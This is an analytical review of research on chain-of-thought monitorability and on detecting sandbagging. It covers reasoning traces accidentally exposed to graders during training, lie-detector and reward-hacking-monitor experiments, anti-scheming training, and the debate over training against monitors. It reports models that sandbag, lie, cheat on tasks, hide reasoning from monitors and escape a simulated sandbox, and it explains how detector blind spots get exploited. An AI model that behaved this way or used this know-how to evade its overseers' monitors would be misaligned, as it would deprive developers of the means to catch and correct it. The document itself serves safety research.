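The graders in these cases were language models. If a grader sees the reasoning trace as well as the answer, it might give a rollout a lower score because the trace mentions cutting corners, even if the grader's instructions don't mention traces. This would add a small, unplanned penalty on that kind of reasoning, which can't happen when the grader sees only the answer.

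In 2026, OpenAI built a system to detect this error, ran it on past training runs, and found that graders had seen traces during some of the reinforcement learning for recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* gives the share for GPT-5.4 Thinking as 1.5% of rollouts. It is unclear whether this means rollouts from all of the model's reinforcement learning or only one part.

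Anthropic's share was larger. It disclosed that about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview had exposed the reasoning trace to the reward function, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same fault affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a comment under the post, a reader quotes what appears to be Anthropic's own statement that the fault affected only office tasks, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a few science and engineering environments. If so, the share of affected episodes must have been well above 8% on those tasks and zero on all others.

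An earlier, separate error had exposed reasoning traces to graders in fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Graders also saw the traces of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

Redwood Research thinks someone inspecting 100 random grader inputs would probably have noticed the larger fault. At 8% exposure, a sample of that size has a more than 99.9% chance of containing at least one reasoning trace, compared with about 1% at 0.01% exposure. A more sensitive check is to change only the trace in a sampled rollout and see whether the grader's score changes.

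### What OpenAI's checks could detect

OpenAI concluded that its accidental grading was unlikely to have had a substantial effect. Graders that could see traces agreed with graders that could not about as often as two graders without traces agreed with each other when given slightly different prompts.

OpenAI also tracked the monitorability score from its paper *Monitoring Monitorability*. This score combines several kinds of test to measure how well a monitor can tell from a model's reasoning what the model is doing. In one test, the question contains a hint that gives away the answer, and the reasoning may or may not reveal that the model used it. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

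OpenAI then ran experiments to find out how much grading it takes to change a model's traces. All but one had more affected samples than any of the released models. The training did not noticeably change the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the traces sounded.

According to Redwood Research, this evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern that the reviewer would otherwise have had about deploying the models. The remaining doubt is mostly about effects too small for OpenAI's comparison to pick up. If two graders with different prompts disagree on 3% of rollouts anyway, another 1% of disagreement caused by the traces would not stand out. The reviewer guesses that a training run might involve ten trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If the trace changed the score in 1% of the 1.5% of rollouts, the pressure would have applied to

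10,000,000,000,000 × 1.5% × 1% = 1.5 billion tokens

The reviewer finds it plausible that even a fraction this small would be more reinforcement learning than almost any published study of the problem has used. Those studies therefore can't establish how much pressure is safe.

This reasoning assumes that the effect on traces shrinks in proportion to the pressure. The reviewer expects this to hold for simple algorithms with small updates, and knows of no strong evidence against it. But it might not hold for a sandbagging model trained with GRPO, where a tiny deduction counts as much as a large one if every rollout in the group fails.

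A slightly lower score for an admission could therefore have its full effect in those groups. Other small variations in the grader's scores would weaken this effect, and OpenAI may not use an algorithm that rescales rewards this way.

### How training could remove a rare admission

The reviewer's main example concerns a model that occasionally writes about wanting power. Suppose it does so in 0.1% of the rollouts that the faulty grader scored, and the grader lowers the reward only in those cases. The share of all rollouts affected is

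1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

or 1.5 in 100,000. (The review prints 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high.) Over the training run, the model could learn to leave these statements out. Its traces would otherwise stay the same, and so would its monitorability score.

The correction makes the comparison with published studies somewhat less alarming, because with ten trillion tokens of training, the pressure would apply to about 150 million tokens instead of 1.5 billion. In a run of ten million rollouts, the grader would penalise about 150 admissions. Nobody seems to have measured whether 150 penalties are enough to remove a statement that a model makes once in a thousand rollouts.

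OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons. They may have read enough traces to know. The reviewer estimates about a 3% chance that the accidental grading suppressed statements of this kind.

Statements about sandbagging could disappear in the same way, because they are also rare and a monitorability score averages over many kinds of behaviour. Imagine a test suite with 10,000 cases of misbehaviour, of which 100 are sandbagging:

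| | Before | After the model stops mentioning sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging cases caught | 60 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| All cases caught | 8,000 of 10,000 | 7,940 of 10,000 |
| Overall detection rate | 80.0% | 79.4% |

A developer could easily mistake a drop of 0.6 percentage points for noise, even though the monitor no longer catches any sandbagging. Reporting the rate for each behaviour separately would reveal the failure, provided the suite contained enough sandbagging to measure.

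The loss would also undermine developers' pre-release checks. Anthropic's case for those checks relies on a sandbagging model mentioning its sandbagging at least occasionally, and training with a faulty grader might remove those mentions.

The reviewer is somewhat reassured that a model that stopped talking about its goals could still reveal a harmful plan when it tried to carry one out. This helps less with sandbagging, since a model can often fail on purpose without writing out a plan.

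### When rewarding the answer changes the reasoning

Hiding a model's reasoning traces from the grader doesn't fully protect them from training pressure. Rewarding or penalising only the final output can still change how the model reasons, an effect known as spillover.

Training on answers can also change reasoning traces, probably in two ways. The same weights produce the trace and the answer, so a model that learns to avoid certain statements in its answers may also avoid them in its traces. Reinforcement learning also acts on the whole rollout, so if a kind of reasoning tends to lead to answers that receive low scores, training makes that reasoning less common.

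Suppose four of eight traces contain a plan to fail, and in two of those rollouts the plan also slips into the answer. The grader sees only the answers and subtracts 1 from those two. All the rollouts would otherwise have scored 0:

| Rollout | Number in group | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan in the trace and the answer | 2 | −1 | −1.73 |
| Plan in the trace only | 2 | 0 | +0.58 |
| No written plan | 4 | 0 | +0.58 |

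On average, the traces with a plan get an advantage of about −0.58 and those without one get +0.58. Training therefore favours traces that don't mention failing, although the grader never read a trace. The effect is weaker if the model reliably keeps its plans out of its answers.

In the experiments by Anwar and colleagues, some models began to write misleading traces even when the reward included no monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* followed the training of two much larger models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.1, and found no material decline in monitorability on average. But on some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning, such as questions with a hint, the traces became shorter and harder to monitor as training went on.

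Training on answers can also reduce a model's control over its reasoning traces, which should make deliberate disguise harder. In OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, a 7-billion-parameter model became more than ten times worse at following instructions about its traces during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

Spillover from grading answers may matter more than the accidents in which graders saw the reasoning. In Redwood Research's post on Anthropic, Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. He thinks this is largely because Anthropic's training in effect optimises against reasoning traces, though not mainly through the faulty graders. The models don't sharply separate thinking from answering, and sometimes reason in the answer, which graders are meant to see.

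Greenblatt also expects this pressure to reduce a model's tendency to write down thoughts it doesn't need to write more than it improves the model's ability to think without writing. A model usually doesn't need to write down that it is sandbagging.

A developer can also pass the damage on to later models. OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes new models on the outputs of older ones, so Redwood Research worries that a new model could inherit an older one's less informative reasoning traces. It thinks inheritance and spillover are both plausibly more important than the small share of accidental grading, and warns against focusing too narrowly on keeping traces out of the reward.

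### How monitorable current models are

In March 2026, the evidence on whether models could disguise their reasoning looked reassuring. OpenAI introduced a suite of more than 13,000 tasks that pair a benchmark question with an instruction about the reasoning trace, such as avoiding a particular word. A low score is good, because a model that can reshape its trace on request might also be able to do so to evade a monitor. None of the current leading models OpenAI tested complied more than 15.4% of the time. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes one failure, in which GPT-5.2 noted that it had used a forbidden word and then used it four more times.

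By September, OpenAI's newest model was much better at this. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives these results for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning when OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading. In some successful simulated attacks, it wrote no reasoning and only used its tools. The tests also found examples of sandbagging. According to the system card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, even a monitor with access to the full context did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

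OpenAI says most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside text about something else, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, as sandbagging often does. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, evades reasoning monitors better in some tests. But Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, accepts that monitors that read both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

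Other developers' models have changed less on this measure. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that Anthropic found only a slight increase in control for Claude Mythos 5.1. Google DeepMind found no increase for Gemini 4 Argon over Gemini 3.1 Pro after adjusting for trace length, but it describes Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models.

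The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from several developers before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude from those tests that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than they expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the findings for a general audience.

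One of those properties is a model's need to write its reasoning down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its reasoning. The previous best was about 6 minutes. This increase is faster than an earlier trend would suggest. *Think Fast* (2026) estimated in June that the length of tasks models can do without written reasoning doubles about every 373 days, and projected that it would pass 25 minutes by the end of the decade. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is only rough.

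A model that can do this much work without writing it down needs less written reasoning to choose a convincing wrong answer. AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning traces, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

AISI also tested monitors that read only a model's actions, by asking models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a restricted computing environment. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

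In 96% of runs in another pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 also considered whether it was being evaluated. AISI still thinks monitoring is useful, especially against behaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. In separate tests for cheating on tasks, AISI found that every model tried to cheat, often without any reasoning about it in the trace.

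Much of this decline may have causes other than penalties on reasoning. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that OpenAI studied its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and attributed the loss of transparency to growing ability, architecture, training methods and efforts to save computing power. A monitor can therefore become less reliable even if nobody trains against it. A small model with a long trace can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one and is easier to monitor, but the longer trace takes more computing power. OpenAI also found that models with more control over their traces were not always better at evading monitors.

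### What the industry recommends

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, recommends keeping this kind of pressure low. Its *Issue Brief* (January 2026) advises developers, all else equal, not to train reasoning traces to "look nice" and, where appropriate, to train them only to produce better outputs and actions. The brief doesn't recommend publishing traces, because public scrutiny could give developers a reason to sanitise them. It also favours architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of thought, at least until researchers have other ways to see what a model is thinking.

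A penalty on traces that mention sandbagging would be hard to reconcile with this norm, but the brief doesn't rule one out. It calls its recommendations one consideration among many and says that process supervision, which rewards individual reasoning steps, might be worth some loss of monitorability. It sets no limit on how many rollouts a grader may see and doesn't address spillover from training on answers.

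Outsiders can't easily check how well developers follow the norm. Davies and Bearman identified five things that developers should disclose, including outside access to raw traces and how much those traces improve a monitor's detection rate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each disclose some of these, but none discloses all five. Disclosure alone may not protect monitorability. OpenAI reported the decline in GPT-6 Astra, drew considerable criticism for it, and released the model anyway.

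## When does training with a detector produce honesty instead of evasion?

Training against a detector produced better-behaved models in some experiments on lying and reward hacking, but in others with fairly similar settings it produced models that fooled the detector. The differences between these experiments suggest what a developer would need to penalise sandbagging safely.

### Training with a lie detector

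For *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each contains a prompt with several facts, a question about one of them, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. An answer counts as deceptive only if the prompt directly contradicts it, so the researchers always know which answers are lies.

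The experiment simulates a developer who can afford careful checking for only some answers. Cheap labellers prefer the lies because they cannot spot them, but expensive labellers reject the lies. A lie detector determines which answers go to the expensive labellers. The detector is a probe trained on 5% of the data that uses the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the end of each answer. Cundy and Gleave could vary its true positive rate from about 35% to 99.8% by moving its threshold.

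An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, the truth earned 1 and a detected lie earned −1. The researchers converted these rewards into simulated choices between the two answers, with an undetected lie beating the truth about 73% of the time. They then trained Llama on the choices in one of two ways:

- **GRPO.** A reward model learned to predict the choices and then scored Llama's own rollouts.
- **DPO (direct preference optimisation).** Llama learned from the fixed pairs of answers, without producing any rollouts. This makes DPO an off-policy method.

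With GRPO, the result changed abruptly. Once the detector's true positive rate fell below roughly 70 to 75%, the trained model lied in more than 85% of its answers. With DPO, lying increased gradually as the detector got worse, and stayed under 25% at realistic true positive rates. Three of the trained models illustrate the difference:

| Training method | Detector's true positive rate | Answers that were lies |
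|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Llama lied in about 22% of its answers before any of this training, partly because some prompts say that outsiders are forcing the assistant to lie. A rate just under 25% is therefore no improvement.

Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO samples several answers to each question and reinforces the ones that score well, so the model can learn which lies the detector misses. DPO gets one pair of answers per question, which makes this hard to learn.

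The strength of KL regularisation also affected how often models lied. When the detector's true positive rate was about 68%, a KL coefficient below 0.05 led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while higher coefficients brought lying down towards zero. The coefficient made much less difference when the true positive rate was about 91%.

Neither safeguard transfers easily to sandbagging. KL regularisation kept Llama close to a reference model that rarely lied, so a developer using it against sandbagging would need a reference model known to make a full effort. DPO would need preference pairs that include good answers, and someone would have to know which answers are good.

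### Why lying paid when the detector caught most lies

Let t be the detector's true positive rate. If a model cannot adapt its lies to the detector, the average reward for lying is

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

Telling the truth gives a reward of 1, and lying gives an average reward of 2 − 3t, where t is the detector's true positive rate. The two are equal at t = 1/3, so above that rate the model should do better by telling the truth. At 70%, the average reward for lying is −0.1, yet the models trained with GRPO lied most of the time at around that rate.

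They could do so because a true positive rate is an average over many kinds of lie. Suppose a detector catches 80% of lies overall, made up of 95% of the lies in four categories of equal size and 20% of those in a fifth:

| Answer | Chance of detection | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lie chosen at random | 80% | −0.4 |
| Lie from the first four categories | 95% | −0.85 |
| Lie from the fifth category | 20% | 1.4 |
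| Truth | never penalised | 1 |

A model that learns to use only the fifth category gets more reward by lying, even though the detector's overall detection rate is well above break-even. Raising the penalty for a detected lie from 1 to 10 would help, but lying would still get more reward than honesty in any category where the detector caught fewer than one lie in twelve.

In practice, the models became mostly honest when the detector caught more than about 90% of lies, even though by this reasoning a single reliable blind spot is enough to make lying earn more reward than honesty. One likely reason is that the reward model had few undetected lies to learn from. With 58,500 training pairs, a detector that catches 90% of lies misses about 5,850, compared with 17,550 at 70%. When Cundy and Gleave gave the reward model the exact rewards, it could learn the blind spots more easily, and GRPO needed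 a better detector to produce honesty. In their appendix, the threshold is about 75% with this reward model and about 60% with the ordinary one, which is lower than the figure in their main text.

Therefore, no fixed true positive rate makes a detector safe to train against. The threshold also depends on how easily training can find the detector's misses. If a sandbagging detector applied the penalty directly, the model would get exact feedback on every rollout, which could raise the threshold above its value here. Cundy and Gleave also expect larger models to learn the blind spots from fewer examples, although their tests on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend.

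In the main experiment, false positives didn't reduce the model's reward, because an expensive labeller reviewed every flag. The researchers also tried a cheaper version in which a flag reduced the reward without any review, so truthful answers that were flagged also earned −1. This version worked about as well at true positive rates of 80 to 90%. Above 90%, where false positives became common, lying increased again. The result is preliminary, but a sandbagging penalty would probably resemble this version, because a labeller can see that an attempt failed without knowing whether the failure was deliberate. A developer who lowers the threshold to catch more sandbagging could therefore cause more of it.

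The break-even rate doesn't apply to sandbagging, because a sandbagged failure earns less than a real success however poor the detector is. The search for undetected cases still happens, at least in groups where every rollout fails.

### Penalising flagged rollouts or discarding them

A developer can also discard flagged rollouts. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) calls this screening and compares it with penalties when training Qwen3-4B on programming problems with GRPO. A program earned 3 points for passing its tests and 0.5 for compiling, but a loophole let the model replace the function that ran the tests. The researchers ran each setup with ten random seeds. Without a monitor, the model learned to exploit the loophole in all ten runs.

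They measured several monitors on labelled examples before using them in training:

| Monitor | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on other examples of deception | 76% | 51% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 235B as a judge | 86% | 67% | 3.5% |
| GLM 5.1 as a judge | 85% | 67% | 4.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 as a judge | 92% | 87% | 4.7% |

When the probe or the Qwen judge triggered a penalty of 3 points, most runs still learned to hack. The researchers then made artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Those with 90% and 70% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as the real monitors. The 70% monitor made more mistakes than the Qwen judge, but its mistakes followed no pattern that the model could learn. This is good evidence for the selection argument's assumption that a penalty teaches concealment only when the detector's misses have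 something in common.

One would not have predicted the 70% result from incentives alone. If honest attempts succeed 35% of the time, as they did on average when hacking began to rise sharply, an honest attempt with the 90% monitor is worth 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 points, and a hack is worth 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8. With the 70% monitor, an honest attempt is worth only 0.65 and a hack is worth 1.4. Although the 70% monitor made hacking worth more than honesty, it did no worse than real monitors with systematic blind spots.

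Accuracy before training was also a poor guide to which real monitor would work best. The Qwen and GLM judges started out about equally accurate, but models trained against them solved 12.7% and 19.4% of the test problems, respectively. In the first three runs against the Qwen judge, its accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34%.

Screening combined with the probe prevented one kind of evasion, in which the model's internal activity shifts until the probe no longer detects a hack. In some runs, the model still learned to hack in ways the probe had missed from the beginning. Screening combined with a judge was no better than a penalty.

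Hacking emerged in four of ten runs even when screening used the true labels and removed every successful hack. The labels did not cover failed hacks or correct programs that also replaced the tests, so those rollouts stayed in training. They became more common, and so did successful hacks. A penalty would have discouraged the successful hacks, but discarding them gave the model no training signal to avoid them.

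With sandbagging, that could be an advantage. In the earlier example of eight failed rollouts, five of them flagged, a penalty reinforced the three unflagged failures. Screening leaves only those three, with equal rewards, so every advantage is zero. If one of the unflagged rollouts succeeds instead, the two methods give these advantages:

| Rollout | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Success | +2.12 | +1.41 |
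| Unflagged failure | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| Flagged failure | −0.71 | none |

On pass/fail tasks, screening therefore never reinforces a failure for escaping the detector. It doesn't help a model that never succeeds, though, and when tasks give partial credit, it can still reinforce the higher-scoring of the failures that the detector misses. Nobody seems to have tried screening on a sandbagging model.

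### A penalty that produced underperformance

Wong and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalties. Weak penalties failed because hacking still earned the model more reward, even when it didn't evade the monitor. Stronger penalties suppressed hacking better but created more pressure to evade the monitor. In a few runs, the model gave up on the problems.

The researchers counted a run as degenerate if its success rate fell below half the original rate without any reward hacking. This happened in 12 of 670 runs, including 40% of those with the harshest penalty. That penalty grew with the monitor's suspicion score and could reach 6 points, twice the reward for a correct program.

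Suppose an honest program fails its tests and the monitor gives it a suspicion score of 0.3. With the harshest penalty, it gets 0.5 − 0.3 × 6 = −1.3 points. A program that compiles but doesn't attempt the problem gets 0.5 points if its suspicion score is zero. In an example run, nearly all the flagged rollouts were false positives like the honest program above. Training reinforced the few empty answers that weren't flagged, and after about 250 steps the model produced only empty answers.

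This is probably the published result closest to what the selection argument predicts. The model learned to fail in a way that the monitor did not flag, even though it had solved about 20% of the training problems at the start. So a model can still learn concealment when its training data includes honest successes, if the penalty is large and falls on many honest failures. But this model had not been sandbagging before the penalty, and anyone reading its empty answers would have noticed the problem. The experiment doesn't show that a penalty would produce plausible failures.

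One remedy that Wong and colleagues recommend, training on easier problems, may not work for sandbagging. With problems that the model solved 49% of the time at the start, only 60% of unmonitored runs learned to hack. Easier problems give an honest model more successes to reinforce, but a model that fails on purpose can fail easy problems too.

### When penalties suppressed cheating

Penalties have worked better when researchers had many labelled examples of the behaviour they wanted to stop. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained a probe on about 133,000 programming attempts by Qwen3-8B, of which about 26,000 contained an attempt to cheat. They then penalised the same model with it during GRPO training. Each rollout earned

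R − λψ

where R is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and ψ is the probe's score, from 0 to 1.

Without a penalty, 82 to 91% of the passing programs cheated. With the penalty weight λ at 2 or 10, 1 to 5% did, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%. With λ at 1, about 30% of passing programs still cheated after 120 steps. At that setting, a detected cheat could earn as much reward as an honest failure or slightly more, so the penalty did little to discourage cheating.

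That argument for a heavy penalty doesn't apply to sandbagging, where a failure earns nothing even if the detector misses it.

How well a probe suppressed hacking probably depended on its training data. Wong and colleagues found that a probe trained on unrelated examples of deception was easy to evade. Another probe, trained on hacks from three earlier runs, suppressed hacking well, though in runs with new seeds the model still learned to shift its internal activity away from what the probe detected. The kind of signal a detector uses matters too. Jiang and colleagues also tried a detector based on the words in the finished files. By step 240, cheating was back to 46% of passing programs, and the text detector missed almost all of it.

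*Countdown-Code* (2026) provides more evidence that penalties can work when researchers can reliably identify the misbehaviour. Penalising detected hacks during training also reduced hacking on other benchmarks, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on another. By contrast, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) studied monitors that could never detect certain hacks, and found that penalising the detectable ones led to a high rate of undetectable hacking.

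At a larger scale, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout the training of two models. The developers gave each confirmed hack a reward of zero, but they also searched for loopholes and closed them, so the zero reward may not fully explain the low rate. The figure excludes hacks that the grader failed to confirm.

A developer could collect labelled examples of sandbagging from model organisms, but not from the model it suspects, because it needs the detector to identify which of that model's failures are deliberate.

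### Training a model not to scheme

Another approach is to teach a model why it should not deceive people, in the hope that it will apply the lesson widely. OpenAI and Apollo Research tried this on the models o3 and o4-mini. Apollo tests models for scheming, which means pretending to share the developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the training taught the models to read a set of principles and reason about them before acting. The first principle forbids covert actions and strategic deception.

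The researchers measured covert actions, which they define as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. They used 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, along with a separate set of conversations resembling normal use of ChatGPT:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
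| Deception in realistic conversations | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The announcement gives no separate result for sandbagging, so these figures don't reveal whether the training reduced it.

Covert actions fell about thirtyfold, but deception in the realistic conversations only halved. OpenAI cautions that the two tests used different methods, and suggests that awareness of being tested may explain part of the gap. The models recognised tests more often after the training. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed thoughts about testing from a model's reasoning, and decreased when they added such thoughts.

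OpenAI does not estimate how much of the improvement comes from models realising they are being tested. Suppose that a model acts covertly or deceives only when it doesn't realise it is in a test, and that training changes only how often it realises this. To reduce covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, training would have to cut the share of tests the model doesn't recognise to about 3% of its earlier level. To reduce deception from 31.4% to 14.2%, it would have to cut that share to only about 45%. Awareness alone is therefore a less plausible explanation for the drop in covert actions than for the drop in deception, though it could account for some of it.

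Researchers can't assume a model is unaware of being tested just because it doesn't mention it. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) describes awareness of evaluation as a persistent problem for behavioural tests of scheming. Its model organism mentioned being tested in at most 1% of episodes, compared with 6 to 23% for the original model and a control.

A model that recognises a test for scheming has a reason to behave well, but training that makes a model better at spotting tests could also help it sandbag only on tests of dangerous abilities. It is unknown whether the principles would outweigh this effect. The models might apply the rule against deception to deliberate failure, or they might consider it responsible to fail a test of a dangerous ability.

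### The unknown true positive rate

Cundy and Gleave recommend using a lie detector in training only if it catches more than 90% of lies on the relevant kind of data. They could measure this rate because the prompts showed which answers were false. In real sandbagging, a wrong answer is easy to recognise, but the data doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly.

The main obstacle to measuring a detector's true positive rate is finding cases of sandbagging without using the detector. If the detector also selects the cases, it will appear to catch all of them, because nobody knows about the ones it missed. The amount of data needed is a smaller obstacle. If a detector caught 29 out of 29 independent cases, a developer could be about 95% confident that its true positive rate was above 90%.

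Model organisms avoid this problem, but results from them may not apply to other models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the blue team correctly classified only one of five models at first, and two of five once it could train them. Five models are too few to estimate a true positive rate. *Did you lie?* ran a larger test on lying, with four lie detectors and 31 models that had been told to lie, and found that detection generally worked better on more capable models. It warns that detectors validated on prompted lies may not work on lies that a model learned through training.

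A detector's true positive rate may fall during training. Wong and colleagues' probe caught 68% of the invented facts and similar hacks in its original training data. When they trained a model to write short biographies, the probe caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged as hacking rapidly increased.

Such a drop makes it hard to interpret a fall in the number of flags. Leaving false positives aside, the expected number of flags is

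flags = rollouts × share sandbagged × true positive rate

Suppose a detector flags 40 of 1,000 rollouts before training and 10 afterwards. If it caught 80% of sandbagged rollouts both times, sandbagging fell from 50 rollouts to about 12. If it caught only 20% after training, the model is still sandbagging in 50 rollouts.

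## How can developers use detectors, or train out underperformance, without teaching evasion?

If a detector flags a model less often after the model is trained against it, the developer can't tell whether the model has stopped sandbagging or learned to evade detection. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping the detector out of training and running it only on the finished model. They can also train out underperformance without a detector, by having the model imitate good work.

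### Rejecting models instead of penalising them

Matt MacDermott's argument for holding a detector back uses a simple example, which the 2026 post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). A developer has a list of training methods, and only 10% of them produce an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers intend. There is also a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. If the developer picks methods at random, 100 finished models would on average divide like this:

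| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 9 | 1 |
| Misaligned | 9 | 81 |

Half of the models that pass are aligned, so a developer who discards each model that fails and tries another method until a model passes has a 50% chance of getting an aligned one.

Suppose the developer penalises failing the test during training instead. MacDermott assumes that a small change to the weights would let any misaligned model pass the test. Training would probably make that change. The 81 misaligned models that used to fail would then pass too, and the chance that a passing model is aligned would return to about 10%.

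The 50% follows from probability theory, but the 10% is a guess about how training behaves. For sandbagging, "aligned" can be read as "making a full effort". The guess is then most plausible for a model that almost never makes a real attempt, because training with the penalty can only reinforce some failures over others.

Rejecting models that fail the detector is expensive because only 18 in 100 pass, so the developer would need between five and six training runs on average to get one that passes. A company might accept that for a short fine-tuning stage, but would be unlikely to accept it for the full training of a leading model.

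### Where rejection stops working

The calculation is easier to vary when written with odds:

odds after passing = odds before × (share of aligned models that pass ÷ share of misaligned models that pass)

In MacDermott's example, this is 1:9 multiplied by 90/10, which gives 1:1, or a 50% chance. If only 1% of methods work and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a passing model has a 2% chance of being aligned.

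Under the formula, training against a detector can still help, since a penalty can change both factors. For example, a penalty might make the test much less informative, so that aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, but also raise the share of aligned models from 10% to 40%. A passing model would then be aligned 57% of the time, which is higher than 50%. Whether a penalty on sandbagging could produce as large an increase in the share of honest models depends on how often the model makes real attempts that training can reinforce.

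MacDermott's example assumes that each training method succeeds or fails independently, but real methods come from the same research community and tend to fail for the same reasons. Suppose there is an even chance that the problem is hard and none of the methods work, or that it is easier and 20% of them do. On average, 10% of methods still work, and a model that passes at the first attempt is still aligned half the time. But a developer who keeps trying methods until a model passes gets an aligned one only about 35% of the time, because in the hard case a misaligned model eventually passes. If ten models fail and the eleventh passes, the chance that it is aligned is only about 19%, because a long run of failures is evidence that the methods don't work.

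Repeated testing also has a simpler problem, which is that more misaligned models get a chance to pass by luck. If a test passes 10% of misaligned models, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will get through. The post quotes Beren Millidge's suggestion to examine models more strictly the more rounds of fine-tuning they have been through, much as statisticians require stronger evidence when they run many comparisons. To keep the risk over ten models to about 10%, the test could pass only about 1% of misaligned models.

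Retries also leak information from the detector into training, especially if the developer studies why one model failed and adjusts the next run. Mowshowitz says in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) that any use of a monitor's findings that affects a later model is a form of training pressure. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, who reported in March 2025 on penalising reasoning about reward hacks, had a similar worry about their own fixes. They thought that fixing only the loopholes a reasoning monitor reveals may steer the model towards loopholes the monitor can't detect. They called this pressure very slight and had found no evidence of an effect.

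### The dispute over training on monitors

The objection to training against detectors goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute now publishes in edited form. Yudkowsky argues that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favours more aligned thoughts and partly favours unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. The essay gives no estimate of how much of each to expect.

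Mowshowitz turns this into a rule that developers should train on a model's final output, and never on how the model arrived at it or on the tools for finding out. The main reason is that developers need those tools to discover misbehaviour, so a developer who trains on them loses that evidence when it matters most. Mowshowitz also worries about incentives, because a penalty quickly makes a model look better while much of the long-term harm falls on other people.

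The OpenAI experiment shows why training against a monitor is tempting. With relatively little training, adding a reasoning monitor to the reward produced a more capable agent that hacked no more than before. The agent learned to hide its hacking only after more training. Baker and colleagues advised against *strong* pressure on reasoning traces, which is a weaker position than Mowshowitz's.

By contrast, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends research into training on model internals in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, without claiming that developers should already do it. He points out that all training rewards some stand-in for what developers want, which most people accept for a model's outputs but object to for its reasoning traces. Nanda sees no principled reason to draw the line there, and thinks whether to do so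 depends on facts that nobody has established yet. Some things may also be easier to specify from a model's internal activity than from its behaviour, such as whether it behaved well only because it knew that someone was watching.

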